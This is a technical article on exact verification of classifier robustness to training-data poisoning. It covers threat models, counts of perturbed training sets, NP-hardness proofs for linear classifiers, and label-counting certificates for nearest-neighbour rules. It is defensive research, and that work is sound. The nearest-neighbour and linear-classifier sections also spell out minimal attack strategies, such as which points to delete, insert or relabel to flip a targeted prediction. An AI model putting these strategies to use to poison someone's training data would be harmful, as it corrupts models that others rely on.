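# Exact verification of robustness to training-set poisoning: why it is hard and when it can be done

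## Stating the question and counting the possible training sets

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds examples to a model's training data, or changes the labels of existing ones, to influence what the model later predicts. Attackers have the opportunity because training examples often come from online repositories or crowdsourced labelling, and altering a few of them can be enough. Researchers have demonstrated successful attacks on malware detectors and facial recognition systems. The attacker may care about only one decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the data so that the model approves the loan.

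Some defences detect traces of a particular attack. Verification instead determines, for a given training set and learning procedure and without changing either, whether any tampering within a stated limit could change one prediction. An exact verifier always gives the correct answer. The problem is intractable in general, but the structure of some learning procedures makes it easy, and much of the research tries to identify those procedures.

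### The definition

A training set T consists of N training points, each with features (the measurements that describe an example) and a label (the class the example belongs to). A learner L is a fixed procedure that turns a training set into a model, so L(T)(x) is the label that the model L(T) gives to a test input x. The budget k is the largest number of training points the attacker may change. The budget and the permitted kind of change determine the perturbation set Δ_k(T), which contains every training set that could result, including T itself.

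Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, call the prediction on x robust if

L(T')(x) = L(T)(x) for every T' in Δ_k(T).

A prediction that fails this condition is fragile.

The definition applies to one input at a time, so a model's predictions may be robust for some inputs and fragile for others. The definition also doesn't use the true label of x, so a wrong prediction counts as robust if no permitted tampering can change it. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, regard this as an advantage, because in practice nobody knows the true label of a new input when the model makes its prediction.

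The learner has to be deterministic, meaning that the same training set always produces the same model. Otherwise a different random seed could change the prediction without an attacker. (Drews and colleagues allow one exception: when there is a tie, they require the prediction to hold for every way of breaking it.) L must also represent the whole training procedure, including any tuning. The nearest-neighbour method, for instance, gives x the most common label among the training points closest to it, and standard implementations use the training set to choose how many neighbours to consult. Li and colleagues describe a case where a poisoned point is too far from x to be one of its three nearest neighbours, but adding it changes the tuned number of neighbours from three to five, which changes the prediction. Verification that fixes the number at three would miss this and could wrongly certify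 the prediction as robust.

### What the attacker may change

Four kinds of change appear in the literature. Under removal, the attacker deletes up to k points. Under relabelling, the attacker changes up to k labels and leaves the features as they are. Gupta and colleagues study this case, arguing that label errors are common in data from outside sources and that features are harder to contaminate. Under insertion, the attacker adds up to k points of their own. Under replacement, the attacker overwrites up to k points, including both features and labels. Each replacement is equivalent to one removal and one insertion, and relabelling is a special case of replacement.

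Removal looks like an odd choice at first, since few attackers want to delete data. The reason for it is that the verifier usually holds a training set that someone may already have poisoned. Suppose the attacker added up to k points, and nobody knows which. The clean training set is then T with those points taken out, so it is one of the sets in

Δ_k(T) = {T' ⊆ T : |T \ T'| ≤ k},

where |T \ T'| is the number of points in T that are missing from T'. If every set in this collection leads to the same prediction, then so does the clean one, whichever it is. Drews and colleagues use this perturbation set for their decision-tree verifier, and Li and colleagues use it for nearest neighbours.

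The guarantee covers only points already in T, not points that someone adds later, and the difference can be large. Suppose a learner copies the label of the single nearest training point, and the hundred points nearest to x are all white while the rest are black. Deleting any 99 points leaves at least one of the hundred, so the prediction is robust to 99 removals, but adding one black point closer to x than any other changes it. Removal is also a poor model of an attacker who overwrote genuine points, because deletion cannot restore the originals. In that case a removal proof shows only that the prediction matches the one the learner would make from the surviving genuine points.

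### Breaking numbers, certificates and attacks

The breaking number of a prediction is the smallest number of changes to training points that can alter it. A prediction with breaking number 7 is robust to a budget of 6 changes but fragile at 7. It is also fragile at every larger budget, because an attacker allowed to change up to 8 points can change just 7.

The breaking number depends on the kind of change. Consider a learner that ignores the features and always predicts the most common label, with ties going to white. Trained on seven white points and two black ones, it predicts white. An attacker who can only delete points must delete six white ones to leave black in the majority, and an attacker who can only insert points must add six black ones. An attacker who can relabel points needs to change only three, since each change takes a vote from white and gives it to black. The same prediction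 therefore withstands five removals but only two relabellings, so a budget is hard to interpret without its threat model.

Published numbers need some care for two further reasons. First, Gupta and colleagues define robustness as the smallest number of label changes that succeeds, and note that others report the largest number that fails, which is one less. Second, their definition does not depend on a particular learner. It counts the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier (one that separates two classes with a flat boundary) fits all the labels and gives x the attacker's chosen label. In one of their examples, changing two labels among thousands is enough for such a classifier to label a handwritten 0 as a 4. A given learner might not pick that classifier, and a learner that tolerates some training errors might change its prediction after fewer label changes.

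A certificate is a proof that a prediction is robust to a stated budget, so it gives a lower bound on the breaking number. An attack is an altered training set that changes the prediction, so it gives an upper bound. If one method certifies a budget of 10 and another finds an attack with 14 changes, the breaking number is between 11 and 14. If the largest certified budget is one less than the size of the smallest attack found, the breaking number is the size of that attack.

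A verifier is sound if it never labels a fragile prediction robust. It is complete, or exact, if it is sound and also identifies every robust prediction. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. The tool that Li and colleagues built returns one of three verdicts. "Certified" means that the prediction is robust. "Falsified" means that it is fragile, and the tool also returns the points whose removal changes the prediction. "Unknown" means that the prediction may be either. The verifier of Drews and colleagues is sound but incomplete by design. It proves many predictions robust, but a prediction that it fails to prove robust may be either robust or fragile.

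A simple method that is both sound and complete is to list the training sets in Δ_k(T), retrain on each, and compare the predictions. Li and colleagues use it as a baseline and point out that it keeps both properties only without a time limit.

### How many training sets there are

Under removal, an attacker who deletes exactly i of N points has C(N,i) ways to do it, where C(N,i) = N!/(i!(N−i)!) is the number of ways to choose i things from N. The attacker may delete any number up to k, so the size of the perturbation set is

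|Δ_k(T)| = C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,k).

The first term is 1, which counts the unchanged training set. Drews and colleagues omit it from their printed sum but include it in their worked example, which has 13 points and a budget of 2. There are 78 ways to delete two points, 13 ways to delete one and one way to delete none, so a verifier that works by retraining must train 92 models, which a computer can do almost instantly. The table shows how the count grows with larger training sets and budgets. Its last two rows come from an experiment with the decision-tree verifier Antidote on images of handwritten ones and sevens.

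| Training points | Budget k | Share of the data | Training sets under removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 15% | 92 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | about 10^23 |
| 13,007 | 1 | 0.008% | 13,008 |
| 13,007 | 2 | 0.015% | 84,597,529 |
| 13,007 | 50 | 0.4% | about 10^141 |
| 13,007 | 192 | 1.5% | about 10^432 |

At a billion retrainings per second, the second row would take about eight million years. The third row is feasible, and people do retrain with each point left out in turn. For any fixed k, the count grows roughly as N^k/k!, a polynomial in N, so enumeration is reasonable for budgets of one or two. It fails because the budgets of interest grow with the data. With 13,007 points, raising the budget from 50 to 51 multiplies the number of sets by about 250.

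Relabelling gives the same count when there are two classes, because each chosen label can change to only one other value. With c classes, each chosen label has c − 1 alternatives, and the term for i changes becomes C(N,i)(c−1)^i. For the 13-point example with ten classes and a budget of 2, the total is 78·81 + 13·9 + 1 = 6,436 instead of 92. For 1,000 points and a budget of 10, going from two classes to ten raises the total from about 10^23 to about 10^33.

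Replacement can produce even more training sets than removal. If the features are real numbers, a single replaced point can take infinitely many values, so nobody can list the perturbation set. Computers store numbers with finite precision, which makes the count finite but still huge. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has 256^784 possible values, or about 10^1888. Replacing or inserting one such image therefore gives the attacker far more possibilities than removing 192 images from the set of ones and sevens.

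### Why a large count does not prove hardness

There are too many possible training sets to check one by one, but other methods could still work, since many problems with just as many possibilities can be solved exactly and quickly.

Suppose someone has 1,000 numbers, may delete up to ten of them, and wants the mean of the rest to be as large as possible. There are about 10^23 choices, but the problem can be solved by sorting the list and deleting the ten smallest numbers. For a fixed number of deletions, the mean is largest when the remaining sum is largest, so the smallest numbers should go. Deleting the smallest number in a list never lowers the mean, so using all ten deletions is at least as good as using fewer. Drews and colleagues use this fact inside their verifier. The share of white points in a group is the mean of a list of ones and zeros, so if a group has seven white and two black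 points and up to two can be deleted, the share must lie between 5/7 and 1.

Something similar can happen with a full learner. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary between two classes, as a stand-in for very wide neural networks. With a suitable setting of the learner, the prediction on x is the sign of a sum with one term per training point, and changing a point's label reverses the sign of only that point's term. One can then find the breaking number by reversing the terms that support the current prediction, largest first, until the sum changes sign. This takes polynomial time, however many sets of labels there are.

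In both cases, the benefit of changing one point does not depend on which other points change. Without that property, the sorting argument fails. In the subset sum problem, for example, we must decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. A number that helps in one combination may spoil another, and nobody has found a method that is fast on all inputs. Most learners retrain on the remaining data, so deleting one point can change the effect of deleting the next. We have to prove separately for each learner whether such interactions make verification hard.

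### Why random testing certifies nothing

If listing every training set takes too long, one might test a large random sample instead. This may reveal an attack, which would disprove robustness, but finding none does not certify robustness, however large the sample.

For example, suppose a nearest-point learner has 1,000 training points, of which the ten nearest to x are white and the other 990 are black. The model predicts white. An attacker with a budget of 10 removals can change the prediction only by deleting all ten white points, which produces one training set among roughly 2.7 × 10^23. A tester who draws a billion sets at random has about one chance in 270 trillion of drawing that set, but anyone who looks at the data near x finds it immediately.

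Sampling estimates the share of training sets that alter the prediction. A billion draws without a violation would give 95% confidence that the share is below about three in a billion, but a collection of this size could still contain about 8 × 10^14 violations. The definition of robustness allows none, because an attacker picks the training set deliberately. Li and colleagues observe that even where a violating subset exists, the vast majority of subsets are often harmless, so the example is an extreme case of a common pattern.

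### Easy to check, perhaps hard to find

Complexity theory classifies the difficulty of a problem by how the running time of the best method grows with the size of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that size, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such a method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class where every "no" has such a proof.

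Suppose the learner is deterministic and runs in polynomial time. If the prediction on x is fragile (not robust) at budget k, an altered training set T' that changes the prediction is a short proof of this. To check the proof, we confirm that T' contains at most k changes, train the model once on T', and compare its prediction on x with the original. Deciding whether a prediction is fragile is therefore in NP, and deciding whether it is robust is in coNP. This argument applies directly to removal and relabelling. For replacement, the new features must also have a short description, as numbers of limited precision do.

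Membership in NP gives only an upper bound on the difficulty. Showing that a problem is hard requires a reduction, a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If every instance of a hard problem translates into a question about poisoning, then a fast verifier would also solve the hard problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. Subset sum is one example, and the standard one is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would put all of NP into P. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), gives this consequence as a reason to believe that P and NP differ.

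As of late November 2026, nobody had proved that P and NP differ, though Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they do at 96%. An NP-completeness result therefore rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and NP differ. It also applies only to the worst case, so particular instances may be easy. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), points out that modern solvers often handle practical instances of NP-complete problems well, and he treats an NP-completeness result as a reason to try other approaches.

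Some hardness results in the literature rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables. NP-completeness leaves open how far above polynomial the running time must be, and ETH allows sharper statements. For example, if ETH is true, no method for finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points can be much faster than trying every group of k, which takes time about n^k. This problem looks much like the search for k training points out of N.

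ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof with a method for 3-SAT that beats every bound of the form 2^(cn). Anthropic followed with its own proof, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a simpler one from the following month. Any lower bound for poisoning verification that assumes ETH therefore rests on a false premise. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), stresses that the conclusions of such results may still be true, and adds that the new method brings no improvement for subset sum. NP-completeness results are unaffected because they never depended on ETH. The refutation also does not speed up any verifier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything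 a computer could store.

Retraining once confirms an attack on any learner, but nobody knows a comparably short proof of robustness that works in general. The obvious proof is the full list of retrained models, which has 10^23 or 10^432 entries. There is also reason to doubt that a short general proof exists. If fragility is NP-complete for some learner, and every robust prediction of that learner had a short checkable proof, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists do not expect. Short proofs of robustness have to come from the learner's structure. For example, when the prediction depends only on whether a mean exceeds a threshold, a sorted list is enough. If deleting the k smallest numbers leaves the mean below the threshold, no other k deletions can raise it above.

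## Finding out whether the question is hard: arbitrary learners and linear classifiers

Unless P = NP, no single verifier works quickly for every learner, so learning procedures still need to be studied separately. The easiest way to show this is to invent a learner whose breaking number is the answer to a known NP-complete problem. Nobody would use that learner, so the argument doesn't show whether the learners people actually use are hard to verify. There is a published hardness theorem for linear classifiers. It is correct, but its proof needs a repair, and it concerns a slightly different question from the one a user of a trained model would ask.

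### A learner built from a graph

A graph consists of vertices and edges, and each edge joins two vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices is a standard NP-complete problem.

Each training point stands for one vertex, and its features list the vertex's neighbours. The learner compares every pair of training points. If no two are neighbours, it returns a model that outputs 1 for every input. Otherwise, it returns a model that always outputs 0. This learner is deterministic and fast, since N points need about N²/2 comparisons.

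If the graph has at least one edge, the full training set gives the output 0. Deleting points changes the output to 1 exactly when the remaining vertices have no edges among them, which means the deleted points include at least one end of every edge. Such a set is called a vertex cover, so the breaking number is the size of the smallest vertex cover. In a triangle, for example, deleting one vertex leaves the edge between the other two, but deleting two leaves no edge, so the breaking number is 2.

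A verifier that was fast for every learner would be fast for this one, and so would solve vertex cover quickly. Fragility under removal is therefore NP-complete for this learner, and unless NP = coNP, some of its robust predictions have no short proof. The argument also works for relabelling if every point starts with the label 1 and the learner ignores any point with a different label.

Exact verification is harder when the verifier can only run the learner and read its predictions. It must then try every training set in the perturbation set, whether or not P equals NP. If it skipped even one, it could not distinguish a learner that changes its prediction only when trained on that set from one that never changes its prediction. For 1,000 points and 10 removals, trying every set means about 10^23 retrainings. Any faster exact method has to use knowledge of how the learner works.

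Such knowledge helps a great deal with the graph learner. Every edge must lose an end, so a verifier can pick any remaining edge, try deleting each end separately, and repeat until no edges remain or the budget runs out. This produces at most 2^k branches for a budget of k. A budget of 10 gives at most 1,024, however many training points there are. An NP-complete problem can therefore still be solved exactly and quickly when the budget is small. For a budget of 192, however, the number of branches could reach about 6 × 10^57.

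ETH would have ruled out any method for vertex cover whose exponent grows more slowly than k. ETH has now been refuted, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover among the problems that gain a subexponential algorithm. The gain is slight, because the new algorithms for 3-SAT take time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), where the exponent still grows almost as fast as n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, therefore propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt introduced as an assumption in 1990. It states that no method decides whether a formula of length L is satisfiable in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. If this is true, no method solves vertex cover in time 2^(k^0.99) multiplied by a polynomial, and the same limit applies to verifying the graph learner.

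### Fitting a linear classifier to changed labels

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each feature and b is the bias. It returns +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. Gupta and colleagues define r as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the test input x its target label. They prove that deciding whether r is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

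Equivalently, r is the smallest number of training errors made by any linear classifier that gives x the target label, because flipping only the labels that such a classifier gets wrong makes it fit the training set.

Because r doesn't depend on a particular learner, it has some odd properties. Deleting the misclassified points would help the attacker as much as flipping their labels, so r is always the same for removal and relabelling, whereas the majority-vote learner of the previous section had different breaking numbers for the two. Inserting points never helps the attacker, because each insertion gives the classifier another point to fit, although an actual learner may well change its prediction after an insertion.

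The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular linear learner is hard to verify. For example, one learner multiplies each training point's features by its label, +1 or −1, and adds up the results to get the weights of a linear classifier with no bias. The classifier's score on x is the sum of y_i(x_i·x) over the training points, where x_i and y_i are the features and label of point i, so flipping a label reverses the sign of one term and doesn't change the others. Sorting the terms gives the exact breaking number, as with the support vector machine in the previous section. So verifying one learner can be easy even when finding r for the class it belongs to is intractable.

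If a learner always returns a linear classifier with the fewest possible training errors, r gives a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must flip. Suppose the learner's classifier makes e errors on the original data, and the attacker flips j labels so that the learner instead returns a classifier f that gives x the target label. The original classifier makes at most e + j errors on the altered data, so f also makes at most e + j errors on that data. Restoring the j labels adds at most j errors, so f makes at most e + 2j errors on the original data. Every classifier that gives x the target label makes at least r errors on the original data, so r ≤ e + 2j, and the attacker needs at least (r − e)/2 flips.

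Most linear learners minimise a smoother penalty, such as hinge loss or log loss, instead of the number of errors, because that is much easier to compute. For these learners, r is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the breaking number. The difference can be large. When Gupta and colleagues made the label changes found by their tool RobustRange and retrained, the test points received the target label in only 17% of cases for a set of handwritten digits, but in almost all cases for a set of tweets.

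### The reduction on a triangle

To prove that finding r is hard, Gupta and colleagues translate a graph with n vertices into training data with n + 1 features. Each vertex becomes a training point labelled −1, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. Each edge becomes a training point labelled +1, with 1s in the positions of its two endpoints and in the last position. The test input has a 1 in the last position only, and its target label is −1.

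For the triangle this gives six training points. The table shows their scores under three classifiers. Classifier A has weights (−1, −1, −1, 3) and bias 0. Classifier B has weights (3, 3, −1, −1) and bias 0. Classifier C has weights (9, 9, 9, 9) and bias −10.

| Point | Features | Label | Score under A | Score under B | Score under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
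| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | +1 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Edge 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Test input | (0, 0, 0, 1) | target −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Classifier A fits all six training points but labels the test input +1, so it doesn't help the attacker. Classifier B labels the test input −1 and misclassifies two training points, those for vertices 1 and 2, which form a vertex cover of the triangle. Flipping those two labels is therefore enough for the attack to succeed.

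Suppose for now that the bias is 0. The classifier labels the test input −1 only if the last weight is negative. An edge point that keeps its label +1 needs a score of at least zero, so the weights of its two ends must add up to more than zero, and at least one of them must be positive. The vertex point for that end then has a positive score and needs its label flipped. So each edge requires a flip, either of its own point or of the vertex point for one of its ends. One flip is not enough for the triangle, because flipping a vertex point meets this requirement only for the two edges at that vertex, and flipping an edge point meets it only for that edge. So r = 2, the size of the smallest vertex cover.

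### Repairing the proof

However, the preprint defines a linear classifier with a bias, which the attacker can choose freely. Classifier C uses this bias to fit all six training points and give the test input −1 without any flips. The same weights and bias work for every graph, because a vertex point always scores −1 and an edge point always scores 17. With a free bias, the construction therefore gives r = 0 for every graph, so r carries no information about vertex covers.

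The mistake is in the step from labels to weights. If two vertex points keep their labels, each point's weight plus the bias is negative. The proof's conclusion that the weights themselves are negative does not follow, because a weight of 9 and a bias of −10 also give a negative sum.

One repair is to consider only classifiers with b = 0, whose boundary passes through the origin. Another, which keeps the bias, is to add n + 1 copies of the all-zero point to the training set, each labelled +1. Then r equals the size of the smallest vertex cover, for the following reasons.

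Any vertex cover gives a linear classifier with bias 1 that assigns weight 6 to each vertex in the cover and −2 to every other vertex and to the last feature. The vertices in the cover score 7 and the others −1. Every edge has at least one end in the cover, so its point scores at least 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. The all-zero points score 1 and the test input scores −1. The attacker only has to flip the labels of the vertices in the cover, so r is at most the size of the cover.

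For the other direction, note that an all-zero point has a score of b. If b were negative, all n + 1 copies would need flipping, which is worse than flipping all n vertex points (the full set of vertices is always a cover). So in the best attack b is at least zero. Now take an edge between vertices i and j, and suppose that both vertex points keep their labels. Then w_i + b, w_j + b and w_(n+1) + b are all negative, the last because of the test input. Adding the three gives

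w_i + w_j + w_(n+1) + 3b < 0.

The edge point's score is this sum minus 2b, which is also negative, so its label must be flipped. Therefore, for every edge, either the edge's own point or one of its ends is flipped. Replacing each flipped edge point with one of the edge's ends gives a vertex cover with no more vertices than flips.

If the training set may not contain duplicates, adding one feature removes the need for them. The n + 1 copies become n + 1 pairs of points, one pair for each t = 1, 2, …, n + 1. The two points in a pair have the values t and −t in the new feature and zero in every other feature. Their scores average b, so a negative bias still forces at least one flip per pair.

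The theorem also requires a proof that the problem is in NP, and this part needs a smaller correction. The proof must show that there is a quick way to check whether a linear classifier fits a given set of changed labels. Gupta and colleagues suggest Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of equations, but the conditions here are inequalities because each score only has to be on the correct side of zero. The check therefore needs linear programming, which also runs in polynomial time. This argument depends on the classifier having a single boundary. Megiddo's *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* proves that deciding whether two hyperplanes (flat boundaries in higher dimensions) can separate two sets of points is NP-complete, so for classifiers with two such boundaries, even checking whether proposed labels fit is hard.

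With copies rather than pairs, the repaired version turns a graph with n vertices and m edges into 2n + m + 1 training points, so the data is not much larger than the graph. This means that, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no exact method for finding r on N training points always finishes within 2^(N^0.99) steps.

### The boundary with the fewest errors

Work that predates the study of data poisoning also supports the theorem. In *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978), Johnson and Preparata studied how to find the half of a sphere that contains the most points from a given set. The problem came from political science. Each point represents a voter's preferences on several issues, and the centre of the densest hemisphere is a position that a majority is likely to support.

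This is the same as finding a linear classifier with the fewest errors. If we append a 1 to each training point's features to account for the bias, and then reverse the sign of every number in the points labelled −1, a classifier is right about a point exactly when the point is in the hemisphere centred on the classifier's weight vector. Gupta and colleagues' problem adds the condition that the test input must get its target label. We can impose this by including N + 1 copies of the test input with that label, so that misclassifying them produces more errors than misclassifying every training point.

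Johnson and Preparata proved that finding the densest hemisphere is NP-complete when the number of dimensions can grow. Their proof uses only the coordinates −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4, so the problem is hard even with small integers. Their result gives a second proof that r is hard to find, at least for boundaries through the origin. Every classifier labels a given test input, other than the origin, either +1 or −1, so the fewest errors any classifier can make is the smaller of the two values of r, one for each target label. Running a fast method for r once per label would therefore solve the hemisphere problem.

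They also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of dimensions d is fixed, using a method that takes about n^(d−1) log n steps for n points. They recommended it for d up to about 4, which means training data with three features. One of the smallest datasets that Gupta and colleagues used has 1,404 images of handwritten digits with 16 features each, for which the bound is at least about 10^50 steps.

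When the number of features and the budget are both small, a better method uses Helly's theorem, a standard result in geometry. If no linear classifier with p features can meet all the conditions, namely the N training labels and the target label, then some group of at most p + 2 of those conditions is impossible to meet. Linear programming finds such a group quickly. The attacker has to give up at least one training point in the group, so the verifier tries each in turn and repeats this up to k times, where k is the budget. For the digits and a budget of 2, this takes at most 1 + 18 + 18² = 343 linear programs, compared with 986,311 ways to flip up to two labels. With a budget of 10, the number of programs could reach 4 × 10^12, and with a budget of 14, which is 1% of the data, 4 × 10^17. The problem is hard only when the number of features and the budget can both grow.

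### Approximate answers

A verifier that can't compute the exact breaking number might instead compute an approximation guaranteed to be within some factor of it. For the graph learner, a simple method achieves a factor of two. It picks an edge, deletes both endpoints, and repeats until no edges remain. If this takes q rounds, the q chosen edges share no endpoints, so every vertex cover needs at least q vertices. The method therefore gives an attack with 2q deletions and a certificate of robustness to up to q − 1 deletions. On a triangle, q = 1 and the breaking number is 2, which equals the upper bound of 2q.

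For decades, no one knew whether a fast method could do better. Dinur and Safra, in *On the hardness of approximating vertex cover*, proved that approximating the smallest cover within a factor of 1.3606 is NP-hard. Khot and Regev extended this to every factor below 2, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to tell whether nearly all the constraints can be met at once or hardly any can, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

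OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, so Khot and Regev's result no longer depends on an assumption. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A separate paper in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of the results from 2026, proves more directly, without using unique games, that approximating vertex cover within any factor below 2 is NP-hard.

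In the repaired reduction, r equals the size of the smallest vertex cover, so these results carry over to linear classifiers. If a fast, sound verifier always certified a budget of at least 51% of r, its answers would determine the size of the smallest cover to within a factor of 1.97, so P would equal NP.

For linear classifiers, a stronger limit than the factor of two was already known. In the 1990s Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk proved, in *The hardness of approximate optima in lattices, codes, and systems of linear equations*, that approximating the minimum number of errors of a linear classifier within any constant factor is NP-hard. That minimum is the smaller of two values of r, so approximating r within any constant factor is NP-hard too. Unless P = NP, no fast verifier can guarantee to certify even 1% of r on all data. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture therefore shows that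 the factor of two is the best possible for the graph learner, but adds little to what was known about linear classifiers.

These results allow the number of features to grow. When the number of features is fixed at p, Helly's theorem gives a guarantee like the one for graphs. The verifier finds a group of conditions that no classifier can satisfy together, sets aside all the training points in that group, and repeats until a classifier fits the rest. Each group forces at least one flip and contains at most p + 2 training points, so the result is within a factor of p + 2 of r. With 16 features the factor is 18, which may be too loose to be useful.

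The quantity to approximate is the number of errors, which matters because the largest number of correct answers is trivial to approximate within a factor of two. Either a classifier or its opposite is right on at least half the points. But if the best classifier gets 990 of 1,000 points right, a guarantee of 500 correct answers doesn't show whether r is 10 or 400.

### Ordinary data

An NP-completeness result does not indicate how common the hard inputs are. Even vertex cover is easy on many graphs. If the vertices fall into two groups and every edge runs between the groups, a polynomial-time method finds the smallest cover.

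The training sets in the repaired reduction also look unlike most real ones. Many of the points are identical, and each of the others has at most three nonzero features. The sets also have many features for their size. Vertex cover stays NP-complete when every vertex has exactly three edges, and in that case there are about 29% as many features as training points. The census data that Gupta and colleagues used has 41 features and 80,136 points, a ratio of 0.05%. But some real data has far more features for its size. When Gupta and colleagues represented sentences from film reviews with the language model BERT, they had 768 features for 6,920 points, or 11%, so a method that relies on the number of features being small would be useless there.

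Asymptotic results also don't determine how a method performs on a dataset of a given size. The refutation of ETH brought no speed-up in practice, and a method with an exponential worst case may still finish quickly on a particular dataset. Sosnin and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, obtained exact answers for small models with a general-purpose solver. On the census data, however, RobustRange's bounds averaged 87 and 2,542 flips, so real data can also leave a wide gap.

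The hardness of exact verification also doesn't protect a defender. An attacker needs only a set of changes that works and fits the budget, not the smallest such set, and may find one with a heuristic search that offers no guarantees. The verifier has to rule out every set within the budget, including those no attacker would find.

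## Nearest-neighbour rules: exact answers by counting labels

With a nearest-neighbour rule, a verifier can rule out every training set within the budget by counting labels near the test input. (K is the number of neighbours that vote on the label, and k is still the attacker's budget.)

If K and the distance measure are fixed, deleting a training point doesn't change the distance from x to any other point, so the remaining points stay in the same order. The prediction depends only on how many of the K neighbours have each label, so it doesn't matter which of several neighbours with the same label an attacker deletes.

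When two points are equally far from x, the tie rule must not depend on the rest of the training set, or a deletion could reorder the remaining points. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, suggest ranking tied points by a hash, a code computed from each point's own features and label. Rescaling can cause the same problem. If a program divides each feature by its spread in the training data, deleting one outlier changes the scale and may change which points are closest.

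### The removal test

When the training points are sorted by distance from x, the neighbours after some deletions are the first K survivors. If r of the deleted points came before the last of these survivors, the new neighbours are the K + r nearest original points minus those r. The verifier therefore only has to consider, for each r from 0 to k, the ways of deleting r of the K + r nearest points. The attacker's best choice is to delete points with the winning label, because each such deletion removes a vote from the winner and none from its rivals.

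Take K = 3 and five training points whose labels, in order of distance, are A, A, A, B, B.

| Deletions r | Labels of the K + r nearest | After deleting r As | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A A A | A A A | A |
| 1 | A A A B | A A B | A |
| 2 | A A A B B | A B B | B |

One deletion fails and two succeed, so the breaking number is 2.

In fact the verifier can skip most values of r. As Li and colleagues prove, if r deletions can change the prediction, so can r + 1, because the attacker can also delete the next point in line, which leaves the K neighbours as they were. For a budget of k it is enough to test r = k. Let c_a(m) be the number of points with label a among the m nearest to x. If a is the current prediction and ties go to the rival, the prediction is fragile exactly when some other label b satisfies

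c_b(K + k) ≥ c_a(K + k) − k.

If ties go to a, the inequality has to be strict.

Finding the K + k nearest points takes one pass to compute distances and, at most, a sort. With 60,000 training points and a budget of 180, there are more than 10^530 possible training sets, but the verifier needs only the label counts among the K + 180 nearest points. It can also find the breaking number, the smallest successful r, by binary search, which takes about eight counts for budgets up to 180.

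The breaking number can be much larger than K, because the next-nearest point replaces each deleted neighbour. If the 103 nearest points are all labelled A and the rest B, a rule with K = 3 still predicts A after any 101 deletions.

The test needs only a small change when the defender trusts some of the points and the attacker can delete only the others. For each r, the verifier deletes untrusted points with the winning label first, then those with a third label, and finally those with the rival's label. It must now try every r up to k, because the next point in line may be trusted, but the running time stays close to linear in the size of the training set.

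### Changed labels, insertions and replacements

Relabelling is even simpler to analyse because it doesn't change the features, so the K neighbours stay the same. Let s_a and s_b be the votes for the winner a and the runner-up b. Changing a neighbour's label from a to b reduces the lead by two, the most that one relabelling can. The breaking number is (s_a − s_b)/2, rounded up, if ties go to b, and (s_a − s_b + 1)/2, rounded up, if ties go to a. Gupta and colleagues could only approximate the corresponding number for linear classifiers. In the example with 103 As, two relabellings are enough to change the prediction, although 101 deletions are not.

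An attacker who inserts points can place them right next to x and give them all the label b. After j insertions, with j at most K, the neighbours are the j new points and the K − j nearest old ones. The attack succeeds if

c_b(K − j) + j ≥ c_a(K − j),

again with a strict inequality if ties go to a. Here the order of the neighbours matters, since insertions push out the farthest ones first. Suppose K = 5 and the vote is three to two for A. If the labels in order of distance are B, B, A, A, A, one insertion pushes out an A and B wins. If they are A, A, A, B, B, the first two insertions only push out Bs, and the attacker needs three.

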